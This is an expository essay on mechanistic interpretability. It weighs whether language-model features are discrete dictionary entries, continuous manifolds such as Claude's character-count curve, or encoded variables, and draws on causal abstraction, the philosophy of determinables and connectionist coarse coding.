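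A plain circle still gives poor resolution. If 150 counts took up one full turn, an error of five characters would lower the inner product by only about 2%. A sharper peak needs more dimensions, and fitting it into only a few makes the curve ripple.

To see why, Gurnee and colleagues start from an ideal arrangement of 150 points around a circle, in which each point is similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions. They then project the points onto the five dimensions that best preserve the pattern of similarities. Because the arrangement is symmetrical, those five are a constant, the sine and cosine of the angle, and the sine and cosine of twice the angle. If each point is similar only to its very closest neighbours, the five have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two points an angle *x* apart is approximately

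(1 + 2 cos *x* + 2 cos 2*x*)/5.

This falls from 1 where the two points coincide to 0 at 72°, drops to −0.25 near 104°, and rises again to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Points that should be unrelated are now slightly opposed or alike. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and they found it in the averages, probes and dictionary entries for Claude's character count. They also produced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the others. On a sphere in three dimensions, the same forces bend the circle into the shape of a baseball's seam. Plots of hues, dates and years in other models have a similar shape.

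Olah had suspected there would be ripples, but they are consistent with both views. On the discrete view, they are interference between overlapping features that share too few dimensions, and both explanations predict the same similarities. The boundary heads' twist is better evidence for the curve. A linear map can't usually slide a wavy curve along itself, but it can if the curve consists of sines and cosines. Claude's curve is close to this form. Sines and cosines capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible.

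### The same curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have looked for the curve in open ones. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) was an early attempt to reproduce part of the study. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers seven models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The five shown here varied widely in how well a linear probe could read the count, but in all except GPT-2 the first three components held about 94% of the variance or more:

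| Model | R² of linear probe | Best layer | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 5 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

In the models where the probe worked well, the averages form a smooth curve in order of position. T-Tech also found SAE entries in Llama and Gemma 2 that respond to particular stretches of the line. GPT-2 models, which predicted fewer than 20% of the line breaks correctly, had a much less orderly curve. Unlike in Claude, the best layer was never one of the first two, and three dimensions captured most of the curve. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so these results show only that the pattern exists.

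T-Tech found that the helix completes a turn about every 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. It seems unlikely that three different models would independently have the same period, and 155 is close to the line length in the test, so the period may reflect the test. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also got 155 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they extended the range to 300 characters, the curve didn't make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and the fit to a helix fell from an R² of 0.69 to 0.18. These models do seem to represent the character count along a curve, but whether the curve looks like a helix depends on the range plotted.

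Todd and colleagues also intervened on the model by deleting the top three components at layer 5. This raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. They also used probes to find the three directions that should hold an ideal helix. Deleting those instead hardly changed the error at widths up to 150, so the directions that define the ideal shape are not quite the ones the model depends on.

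They then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, without training the model on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the task. The helix accounts for only a little of this large improvement. Training the activations so that a simple probe gave the correct count, with no shape specified, reduced the error to 7.9. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error from 13.5 to just 12.9. These results are closer to what one would expect if the unit were the count rather than the shape.

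Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, also found the mechanism of matching two curves in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. When they asked the model to write sentences with a set number of words, three heads in one layer responded at different, overlapping distances from the end of the sentence. When they gave it random strings of equal length, the same heads compared the current position with the target length on two aligned curves, with the same ringing as in Claude.

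Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two strings of 30 to 50 characters, but replaced the activations at their closing marks with ones from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at roughly the shorter length. They also found signs that the same heads operate near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it uses a different company's model and a different task, and reproduces both the comparison and the shape.

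### Taking a block of directions as the unit

If manifolds are the units, researchers need a way to find them without first knowing the variable. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this by changing what an SAE has to keep sparse. They divide the dictionary into blocks of, for example, three directions each, and limit the number of active blocks rather than the number of active directions. An active block can use any combination of its directions, including negative strengths. The ideal version of the method finds the strengths *z* that minimise

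½‖*x* − *zD*‖² + λ × (number of active blocks),

where *x* is the activation, *D* is the dictionary, and λ sets the cost of using another block. Fel and colleagues derive this formula from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed, with the extra assumption that each manifold lies in a small flat subspace. Rotating the directions inside a block makes no difference to the result, so none of them is privileged, just as Olah thought that no ray on a manifold is privileged.

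Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the method on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. They recovered the individual shapes with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an SAE. Since the data had the structure that the method assumes, this shows only that the method works when its assumption is true. An earlier method that also uses multidimensional units scored 0.38 because it assumes that each activation comes from a single unit. When Fel and colleagues changed it to add units together, it scored 0.88.

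Nobody knows the right answer for real activations, so the paper compares methods by how many bits they need to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. For example, specifying which 4 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 35 bits, while specifying 12 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 110. This helps only if the directions in a block are usually needed together, as they seem to be in DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions there, and blocks of sixteen used only about three directions on average.

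Fel and colleagues also re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They found that a single block covered every orientation, whereas earlier researchers had found separate neurons and SAE entries for narrow ranges. As the orientation makes one full turn, parts of the block's activity go around once, twice and three times, and these account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The part that goes around twice helps explain why some curve neurons repeat their response after 180° instead of 360°, which researchers had noticed years earlier.

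This is progress towards finding manifolds automatically, but a block is a flat subspace, which could contain a shapeless three-dimensional cloud of points as easily as a curve. Fel and colleagues had to fit a separate map inside each block before they could steer an image generator along the shape they found there. All their evidence from real networks comes from image models, and they suspect that blocks in their present form would suit language poorly.

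### The cost of a geometric description

Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the ten entries as two descriptions of the same object, and don't claim that the curve is the only correct unit. They credit the entries with the discovery. They first tried to understand the task with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, didn't expect the model to hold the width only at line breaks, and were training probes for a single dimension.

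They argue for the curve because it makes the explanation simpler. The comparison of count and width is a long list of interactions between pairs of entries when described through dictionary entries, but a single twist when described geometrically. They call the extra work of the first description a "complexity tax". Simplicity is a good reason to use the curve, but a weaker reason to think the curve is the network's own unit, since a simpler description of a system doesn't have to match its parts.

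The geometric description also has drawbacks. To draw the curve, researchers have to label every activation with its value, which is easy for a character count but much harder for a concept with no obvious scale. Gurnee and colleagues expect the approach to be difficult for variables that aren't known in advance. They used only dictionary entries for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum". They also think the final decision involves more than a flat boundary, because the model can handle words made of several tokens.

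One of their findings fits poorly with the view that only the curve is real. Dictionaries of different sizes produced entries with very similar ranges, and those ranges widened in the same way along the line. If the tiles were arbitrary, larger dictionaries should have cut the curve into narrower pieces. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the entries a natural place to begin. If they are right, this curve has a preferred division into pieces, and some of its rays are privileged.

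Gurnee and colleagues did find some splitting, but it involved a second variable. Three entries were active over roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. This suggests that the activations vary with line width as well as character count. If so, the full shape may be a surface, which looks like a curve because they averaged over all widths at each count.

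## The view that the encoded variable is the feature

Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for the character count bends through about six dimensions, while three are enough for most of the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. If the curve were the feature, the two models would have different features. It seems more natural to say that both represent the number of characters on the line, in different ways. On this view, the feature is the variable, and the curve only represents its values.

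*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes close to defining a feature as the encoded variable. It calls the relevant variables in a model's computation "features" and compares them to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit them to explain what they observe.

### One variable on curves of different shapes

The same issue arises in neuroscience, where many neurons respond most strongly to one value of a stimulus and less to values further away. As the stimulus varies, the population's responses trace a one-dimensional curve. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains that if each neuron responds to a narrower range, this curve bends more sharply and spreads over more dimensions, even though the stimulus variable is the same.

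*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* defines a feature independently of activations, as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them (a metric space). For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted in the shorter direction around the year. A feature with only one possible value is an ordinary discrete feature. The activation is a sum with one term for each feature that is present, much like the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use. In this paper, each term is a strength multiplied by a vector of length one that depends on the feature's value. This separates whether a text mentions a date from which date it mentions.

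The paper then assumes that the correspondence between values and vectors is one to one and continuous. These assumptions only loosely constrain the shape the vectors form. A cyclic variable has to lie on a closed loop, and a variable with seven separate values on seven separate points, but the loop can bend in any way as long as it doesn't cross itself.

The shape of the curve may also depend on what later layers need. Suppose a variable *z* runs from 0 to 1. If later layers need only *z* itself, a simple arc is enough, because a weighted sum can read *z* from it. If they also need *z*² and *z*³, the curve has to bend through more dimensions. Two models that use the same variable for different purposes could therefore represent it with different curves. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives the example of a car's position, a single number that a model may store along a curve.

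### How researchers test for a variable

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the idea of a variable a precise form. A causal model consists of some variables, a range of possible values for each, and rules for calculating some of them from others. Researchers write down a small causal model of how a network might solve a task, then look for its variables inside the network. For questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?", the small model could have a starting day *D*, a number of days *N* and an answer *A*, with the rule

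*A* = *D* + *N* (mod 7).

An alignment between the small model and the network specifies which part of the activations carries each variable, and which states of that part represent each value. The part doesn't have to be a group of neurons. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that rotates its two inputs by 20°, so that each neuron in the next layer holds a mixture of both. Rotating the coordinates back by 20° recovers the original variables. In a trained network, researchers don't know the rotation in advance and have to learn it.

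They test the alignment with an interchange intervention, which is patching confined to the part that carries one variable, and check whether the answer changes as the small model predicts. Suppose the first prompt asks for three days after Friday and the second for five days after Tuesday. The small model makes a different prediction for each variable:

| Value copied from the second prompt | Predicted answer to the first |
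|---|---|
| none | Monday |
| starting day | Friday |
| number of days | Wednesday |
| answer | Sunday |

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, carried out this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B. They learned a matrix *R* whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length one. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations on the two prompts, the new activation is

*h*₁ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*₂ − *R*ᵀ*h*₁).

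This swaps only the part of the activation that lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace. For weekdays, *k* = 8 gave the best results.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. At the last token of the prompt, just before the neurons in layer 18, this accuracy was above 95% for both the starting day and the number of days. Just after those neurons, it reached 100% for the answer, and Feucht and colleagues could no longer swap the inputs cleanly. When they used months instead of days, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points.

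None of this depends on the shape. Eight dimensions can hold a ring or seven perpendicular directions. Swapping the answer at that token worked in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not find a ring for the answer there. They could reliably find one only from layers 22 to 25. They searched just the first five principal components, so they may have missed an earlier ring. If layer 18 has no ring, one variable takes at least two shapes in a single run, and anyone who identifies the feature with its shape would have to say that one feature replaces another.

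The variable view also implies less than the manifold view about the space between the values. Geiger and colleagues define an alignment only for states that the network reaches on some input. The alignment therefore assigns no value to the sum of the Monday and Thursday vectors unless some prompt produces that sum.

### Determinables and determinates

Philosophers use the terms "determinable" and "determinate" to describe the relation between a variable and its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, an article by Jessica Wilson, traces the terms to W. E. Johnson's *Logic* (1921). Colour is a determinable, and red and blue are determinates of it. The terms are relative, because red is itself a determinable with scarlet and crimson as determinates. Likewise, day of the week is a determinable and Monday is one of its determinates.

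Johnson wanted to distinguish this relation from the one between a kind and its species. On the traditional analysis, a human is an animal that is also rational, so the species is the kind plus a further property. But no further property turns being coloured into being red. Determinates of the same determinable also exclude each other. A red thing can't also be blue all over, although it can be square. Johnson also noted that we can compare how much determinates differ. For example, red differs more from yellow than from orange.

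Arthur Prior added in 1949 that determinates of one determinable all characterise a thing in the same respect. Red and blue, for example, both characterise it by its colour. A list of discrete features leaves this out. If the list contains Monday, Tuesday and "written in French", it doesn't show that the first two characterise a thing in the same respect and the third in a different one.

Johnson also observed that colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation. Eric Funkhouser (2006) built a model from this idea. He calls each way in which determinates can differ a determination dimension, and uses these dimensions as the axes of a space. The determinable is the whole space, red is a region of it, and a fully specific shade is a point. *B* is a determinate of *A* on three conditions:

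- *A* and *B* have the same determination dimensions;
- *B* keeps whatever cannot vary in *A*, as every type of triangle keeps its three sides;
- *B*'s region is a proper part of *A*'s.

In 2001, David Denby proposed that a determinable is a metric space together with a function that assigns each object a point in it. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* defines a feature in almost the same way, with texts in place of objects.

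Funkhouser's model fits activations well if only the coordinates along the curve count as determination dimensions. Claude's character count then has one dimension rather than six. The weekday ring also has one, the angle, because distance from the centre reflects only strength. Funkhouser allows a dimension to have separate values, so the seven days fit the model whether or not anything lies between them.

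### How well the comparison fits

The rules for determinables hold for days but may not hold for a network's activations. Exclusion is the clearest example. A date can't fall on both Monday and Thursday, but a network can add the vectors for the two days, and an activation may reflect two candidate days when a text leaves the day open. Exclusion may have exceptions even for ordinary properties. David Armstrong pointed out that a sauce can be both sweet and sour, and Wilson (2013) describes an iridescent feather that is red from one angle and blue from another, so it has a colour but no single colour.

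The variable's values still exclude one another if the activation represents how likely each day is, rather than which day it is. An even split between Monday and Thursday is then a single value, and it excludes every other split.

The second rule is that whatever has a determinate also has the determinable. Anything red is coloured, and a text that mentions Monday mentions a day. The sum in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds* satisfies this rule by construction, because an input has a value for a feature only if the feature is present.

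The reverse rule, that anything coloured must have some particular colour, is less certain to hold for representations. In Evan Fales's example, someone can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of spots. A language model could likewise represent that the next word will be a day without representing which one. The plane of the heptagon cannot represent this, because the seven vectors add up to zero, so "some day or other" would be the same point as no day at all. The network would have to use another dimension to mark that a day is present.

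Determinates should also differ along shared dimensions. The heptagon satisfies this rule and preserves Johnson's comparisons, but seven perpendicular vectors would not. They may still qualify, because comparison also fails for some accepted determinables. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether a pentagon is more like a square or a hexagon.

The hardest rule to apply is that a determinate is not the determinable plus something else. Any set of vectors has an average, so researchers can always write a Monday activation as the average over all seven days plus a remainder. This resembles the analysis of a human as an animal that is also rational, but the arithmetic alone is not evidence that the rule fails. It matters more whether the remainder has any effect by itself.

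Wilson (2009) distinguishes properties by their causal powers, and requires that the powers red has beyond those of colour don't form a property of their own. This suggests a test in which researchers add the Monday remainder to an activation that has nothing to do with days. If this still pushed the output towards Monday, "day" and "Monday" would look like separable parts, and the comparison with determinables would be misleading.

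### Whether the determinable or the determinate is the cause

An argument by Stephen Yablo (1992) supports explaining a network's behaviour by the values of a variable rather than by exact activations. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at any shade of red pecks at a crimson patch. Saying that it pecked because the patch was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Philosophers say that red is *proportional* to the effect and crimson is too specific. Geiger and colleagues apply this idea to the choice of values in a causal model. They use proportionality as a guide to how far researchers should take value merge, an operation that treats several values as one.

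An exact activation, like crimson, can be too specific to be the cause. The activation that carries "Friday" presumably varies a little with the wording of the prompt. If every version leads to the same answer, the cause of the answer is that the day was Friday. "The prompt named a day" is too general to explain why the answer to "three days after Friday" was Monday, because a different day would have led to a different answer. But it may explain why the answer was the name of a day at all. The determinable and the determinate can therefore each be the proportional cause of something, and Yablo holds that they never compete.

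Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives object that determinables are redundant because determinates already supply all the causal power. The objection seems especially strong for a neural network, where anyone with the weights can calculate the output from the exact activation. But proportionality concerns which differences in the activation affect the answer, and the complete calculation doesn't single out those differences.

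Wilson (2012) defends the stronger claim that some determinables are as fundamental as their determinates. Wilson argues that no combination of determinate facts accounts for the fact that a scarlet thing's instance of red could have been maroon instead, even though the determinate facts seem to settle that the thing is red. A list of seven weekday features similarly omits the fact that they are alternatives. But a network's weights determine what would happen if Friday replaced Monday, so there is no need to treat the variable as fundamental. The argument is still a good reason to include the variable in a description of the network.

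The right level of detail also depends on the effect. Feucht and colleagues found that at layer 18, the answer to a question about months is still an ordinary sum. For six months after August, the sum is 14, which the model turns into February only later. Sums of 3 and 15 are equivalent for the final answer, because both lead to March. But when they copied these activations into prompts that asked for a plain addition, sums of 3 and 15 always led to different numbers. So the month is proportional to the model's answer to the month question, and the sum to its answer to the addition.

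The activation at layer 18 seems to count both as a month and as a number. That would conflict with Johnson's view that a determinate can belong to only one determinable, as described in *Determinates vs. Determinables*, an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Features as functions over a domain

So far, a variable has had one value at a time. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, study features that assign a number to every point of some domain. A model might, for example, hold a probability for every day of the week. They call such a function a feature field, and read it with a linear field probe, which gives each point *z* of the domain its own vector Ψ(*z*). The value of the field at *z* is then the inner product

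*f*(*x*, *z*) = *x*·Ψ(*z*),

where *x* is the activation. Yocum and colleagues prove that the arrangement of the vectors Ψ(*z*) determines exactly which functions an activation can represent in this way.

In the heptagon, if each day's probe vector is its point on the ring, the readings from a Tuesday activation form a single wave that peaks at Tuesday. Any other activation in the plane gives the same wave, shifted and scaled, so no activation can represent a function with two separate peaks. For example, the sum of the Monday and Thursday vectors gives readings of 0.40 at Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 0.10 at Monday and Thursday.

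Suppose the network adds two dimensions in which the days go around the circle twice, so that day *k* also has the coordinates cos(4π*k*/7) and sin(4π*k*/7). The sum of the Monday and Thursday vectors now has a dot product of 1.72 with each of those two vectors and at most 0.12 with any other day's vector. The extra bends in the curve let the activation represent two days at once. The shape of the curve therefore limits what a network can express about the variable.

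In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used field probes on Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely followed the same distribution. The activations lay along one curve as the mean varied and along another as the spread varied, and the predictions had a similar geometry. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post on LessWrong, reports the same correspondence.

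Sarfati and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish nine means between 300 and 700. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15. The probe vectors changed smoothly with the mean, and they could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. They note that probes for unrelated classes, such as cats, dogs and horses, would not normally behave like this. A probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only for nearby means, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

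They also emphasise that the probe vectors are arranged differently from the activations. One variable can thus have two shapes in the same layer, one formed by the activations and one by the probe vectors used to read them. This supports the view that the variable is distinct from any one shape.

It is less clear that their result requires a field. A normal distribution over a thousand numbers is a function, but its mean and spread specify it, so a variable with two determination dimensions could equally describe the activations. When the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, while its predicted spread took about 300 tokens to return to the right value, which suggests that the two can vary separately. Describing the variable as a field would add more if a model represented distributions that a few numbers can't specify.

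### Whether the variable is only a label

Sceptics can object that the network contains only the geometry, and that "day of the week" is a label researchers have attached to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. By this standard, a tidy plot is not enough to support the label, which must also help explain what the network does.

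Interchange interventions provide some of that support, since the label "starting day" predicts how the model's answer changes when researchers swap one part of an activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats the different things that researchers call features as all being internal units they can intervene on. A variable fits this description once researchers have aligned it with part of the model's activations.

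The tests can also fail. Geiger and colleagues point out that an alignment breaks down if two inputs produce the same internal state but should have different values of the variable. In Llama, the search found the starting month just before the neurons in layer 18 but did much worse just after them, so it doesn't find a variable everywhere researchers look. However, researchers use training to find the subspace that makes the swaps succeed, and success would mean little if the alignment were flexible enough.

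A label can also pass the test and still be incomplete. At layer 18, the label "month" predicted with 100% accuracy the effects of swapping the answer, but the activation also differed between a sum of 3 and a sum of 15. Feucht and colleagues could detect this difference only by copying the activations into a different task.

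## The view that both are descriptions of one code

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, found that a group of discrete units with overlapping ranges can represent a continuous variable. If language models do the same, the discrete features that tile a curve and the curve itself may be two descriptions of one code, and it may make no sense to ask which is really the feature.

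### Value units and variable units

The most direct way to encode a variable is to give each value its own unit, which Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed in 1982 as the unit/value principle. The day of the week then takes seven units, with one on at a time. A single unit can instead represent the value by its level of activity, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. In *Cortical connections and parallel processing* (1986), Ballard called these value units and variable units, and argued that the brain could plausibly use value units.

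Walters (1987), in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*, treats the difference as one of memory. Representing 150 character counts takes either one variable unit with eight bits of memory or 150 value units with one bit each. A variable unit also holds only one value at a time, while value units can represent two values at once if two of them are on. In current terms, a value unit resembles a discrete feature, and a variable unit resembles a quantity encoded along a single direction.

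The number of value units needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sullins (1985), in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, gives it as *N*ᵏ for *k* variables with *N* values each, so encoding the position of a dot on a 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 units. Two separate groups, one for each coordinate, would take only 200. But Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, point out that two dots would then turn on two units in each group, and nothing would show which horizontal position belonged with which vertical one. Using a unit for every combination, an idea that tensor products generalise, avoids this confusion but again requires 10,000 units.

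### Ten units on a line

Coarse coding, which Hinton and colleagues analyse in the same chapter, gives each unit a broad zone that overlaps with others. A unit is on whenever the value falls in its zone. One active unit locates the value only roughly, but all the units together narrow it to the region where the active units' zones overlap, outside the zones of the inactive units.

Ten on-off units can encode position on a line from 0 to 115. Unit 1 is on from 5 to 20, unit 2 from 15 to 30, and so on in steps of ten up to unit 10, which is on from 95 to 110. At position 17, units 1 and 2 are both on, and at 22 only unit 2 is. The code changes only where an interval starts or stops. Ten intervals have twenty ends, so they can cut the line into at most 21 stretches. All the units are off in both of the outermost stretches, so there are only 20 different codes. Without overlap, ten units could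 give at most 11 codes, one for each unit and one for when all of them are off.

On-off units can't distinguish 16 from 19, because both lie in the same stretch. Graded activity removes this limit. Put the centres of the ten units at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and let each unit's activity fall evenly from 1 at its own centre to 0 at its neighbours' centres. Position 17 then gives 0.3 on unit 1 and 0.7 on unit 2. Averaging the two centres with these weights returns the position:

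0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17.

Without noise, the ten units can now represent every position from 10 to 100 exactly.

Walters shows that a unit's response doesn't have to fall off in a straight line. If all the units have the same single-peaked response curve and at least two are active, a reader who knows the curve can slide its mirror image along the pattern of activities until it fits, and the peak marks the value. A cruder method is to pick the most active unit, which is quick but allows only ten answers, one for each unit. Walters suggests that human vision may use both methods, the quick one to separate textures at a glance and the slow one to judge the exact tilt of a line.

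Overlap also affects learning. In *Connectionist value units*, a commentary on Ballard's article, Barnden (1986) asked whether the connections between value units are innate or learned, and saw difficulties if they are learned. One difficulty with strictly separate units is that adjusting the connections of one does nothing for its neighbours. When patterns overlap, as Hinton and colleagues explain, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like them.

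### Width and the number of variables

Hinton and colleagues found that broader zones make a code more accurate when it represents two or more variables. They define accuracy as the number of times the code changes as a point moves a standard distance in a straight line. Suppose the zones are circles of radius *r*, scattered at random over a plane. A line across the plane enters every circle whose centre is within *r* of it, and those centres lie in a strip of width 2*r*. Doubling the radius doubles the width of the strip, so the line crosses twice as many boundaries.

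For example, 100 units can encode position in a square with sides of length one. If each unit has its own cell in a ten-by-ten grid, a horizontal line across the square passes through ten cells. If each unit is instead on within a circle of radius 0.1, the line crosses about 20 circles, or about 40 if the radius is 0.2, and the code can change both when the line enters a circle and when it leaves. Broad units convey more information because they are on more often. A unit that is on 1% of the time conveys only about 0.08 bits on average, while one that is on half the time conveys a full bit.

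For *n* units and *k* variables, the general result is

accuracy ∝ *n r*ᵏ⁻¹,

compared with the *k*th root of *n* for a grid of separate units. With six variables, doubling the radius therefore multiplies the accuracy by 32. With one variable, the exponent is zero and the width drops out. The line is then the whole space, so there is no strip beside it from which wider zones could reach in. A point moving along it already crosses both ends of all ten intervals, and making them longer only moves the ends.

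This analysis assumes on-off units without noise. For noisy graded neurons, researchers use the Fisher information, which measures how much the responses change with a small change in the variable, relative to the noise. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* explains that when the response curves become twice as wide, each neuron's slope halves, so its contribution to the Fisher information falls to a quarter. With one variable, twice as many neurons respond, so the total halves. With two variables, four times as many respond, so the total stays the same. By the same arithmetic, the total doubles with three variables.

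Under noise, wide response curves start to have an advantage at three variables rather than two. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived a general rule for this effect of dimension that doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curves. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, found that when the range of values is limited, narrow curves are better for one or two variables, and for three or more there is a best width. According to *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, the best code for one feature among several is narrow in that feature and broad in the others, but accuracy falls sharply if the curves are so narrow that the neurons' ranges no longer overlap enough.

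If these results carry over to dictionary entries, accuracy alone doesn't explain why Claude's entries for the character count are so broad, since the count is a single variable. A shortage of dimensions explains it better, because narrower responses would need more than the six or so dimensions that the curve takes up.

### Two values at once

Coarse coding works less well when several nearby values are present together. In the graded example, position 14 gives activities of 0.6 and 0.4 on the first two units, and position 16 gives 0.4 and 0.6. If the network represents both positions by adding their activities, each unit has an activity of 1. But positions 12 and 18 also give 1 and 1, and so do 10 and 20. Someone reading the activities can tell that the average position is 15, but not which two positions produced it. Positions 14 and 86 don't have this problem, because they activate different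 pairs of units.

Hinton and colleagues therefore recommend zones about as wide as the usual gap between values that are present at the same time. They describe this as a trade-off between accuracy, which is how exactly the code locates one value, and resolution, which is how well it keeps two values apart. A line of text has only one character count, so the model loses nothing from the trade-off there, but it matters more when a text mentions two dates.

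### The modern claim of duality

Gurnee and colleagues call discrete features and the feature manifold "dual lenses on the same underlying object". The ten units on a line show how this can be. As the position moves from 10 to 100, the ten activities trace a path through a ten-dimensional space, in straight segments from one unit's peak to the next. Anyone who knows the activities can work out the position, and vice versa. If each unit also has a direction in a larger activation space, the path becomes a bent line there, with a corner at each unit. Claude's ten entries reconstruct its character count in much the same way.

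Gurnee and colleagues claim less than the word "duality" suggests. They write that the two descriptions are "sometimes" equivalent, and that the entries describe the count completely, except for reconstruction error. They generally expect geometric structures to allow both one set of coordinates for the whole shape and a local, discrete approximation. In a related defence of SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, so the only remaining question is whether it has organised that geometry in a form people can use.

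The translation is also easier in one direction. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* shows that the units' response curves determine the geometry, but not the reverse. For example, if two units' activities are the cosine and sine of an angle, their joint activity traces a circle. Rotating the circle by 45° gives each unit a different preferred angle but leaves every distance between points unchanged. With more units, a rotation can change the response curves so much that they no longer resemble the originals. A later layer that computes weighted sums could still extract the same information by using different weights.

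Unlike the curve, the list of units therefore specifies which unit responds to what. For neurons in a brain, this is a fact about real cells. For an SAE, it may be a fact about the network or only about the dictionary, which is the old dispute over tiling. Translating the curve into entries is less arbitrary if the curve has a preferred division into pieces, as Claude's may.

The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on exact counts also give a slightly different kind of estimate from the curve. The model's estimate is the nearest point on the curve to the activation, and the activation's length within the curve's subspace indicates the model's confidence. The probes assign a probability to every count. The two methods should roughly agree on ordinary activations, but the probes could give the highest probabilities to two separate counts when an activation is far from the curve, even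 if the curve has only one nearest point.

### When the two descriptions are equivalent

The choice between the descriptions is just a matter of convenience only if they agree on the plotted activations and also lead to the same predictions about what later layers do, including when researchers change the activation.

One requirement is that the network uses the values between the units' peaks. Coarse coding doesn't guarantee this, because Hinton and colleagues extend it to items with no continuous scale, where each unit stands for a set of items. Suppose seven on-off units each respond to one day of the week and its two neighbours. Only Tuesday turns on all three of the units centred on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. PCA places the seven patterns in a regular ring, and its first two components hold 84% of the variance. Yet no pattern lies between Monday's and Tuesday's, and on-off units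 could not produce a gradual transition from one to the other. The discrete description covers everything this network can do, and a curve through the patterns adds points that never occur. The character count differs because most counts fall between the peaks of two entries.

The equivalence also depends on how later layers read the units. If a later neuron adds up their effects, its response at position 17 is 0.3 times the effect of unit 1 plus 0.7 times the effect of unit 2. This response changes gradually with position, and both descriptions account for it equally well. Hinton and colleagues note that this limits the usefulness of coarse coding to tasks in which the right response to a value is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, as is usually true of positions in space.

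Now suppose that later neurons apply a threshold of 0.5 to each unit separately. Positions 16 and 24 then have the same effect, because both push only unit 2 above the threshold, while 14 and 16 have different effects. A probe could still recover the exact position from the activations, but the network would be using only ten values. Two layers may also use the same activation differently, one relying on the strongest unit and the other on the whole pattern, like the quick and slow methods that Walters describes. The continuous description would then be right for the second layer and needlessly detailed for the first.

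The two descriptions can predict different results for an intervention even when both fit every natural activation. In the ten-unit code, position 17 has unit 1 at 0.3 and unit 2 at 0.7, while position 20 has them at 0 and 1. If unit 2 means "about 20", raising it from 0.7 to 1.7 should move the code from 17 to 20, but no position has activities of 0.3 and 1.7. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a reason why steering with a single SAE entry is often ineffective or brittle, since changing one entry pushes the activation off the manifold. A defender of the discrete description can correct the prediction by adding the rule that only neighbouring units are active and that their activities sum to 1, but that rule is just a definition of the path.

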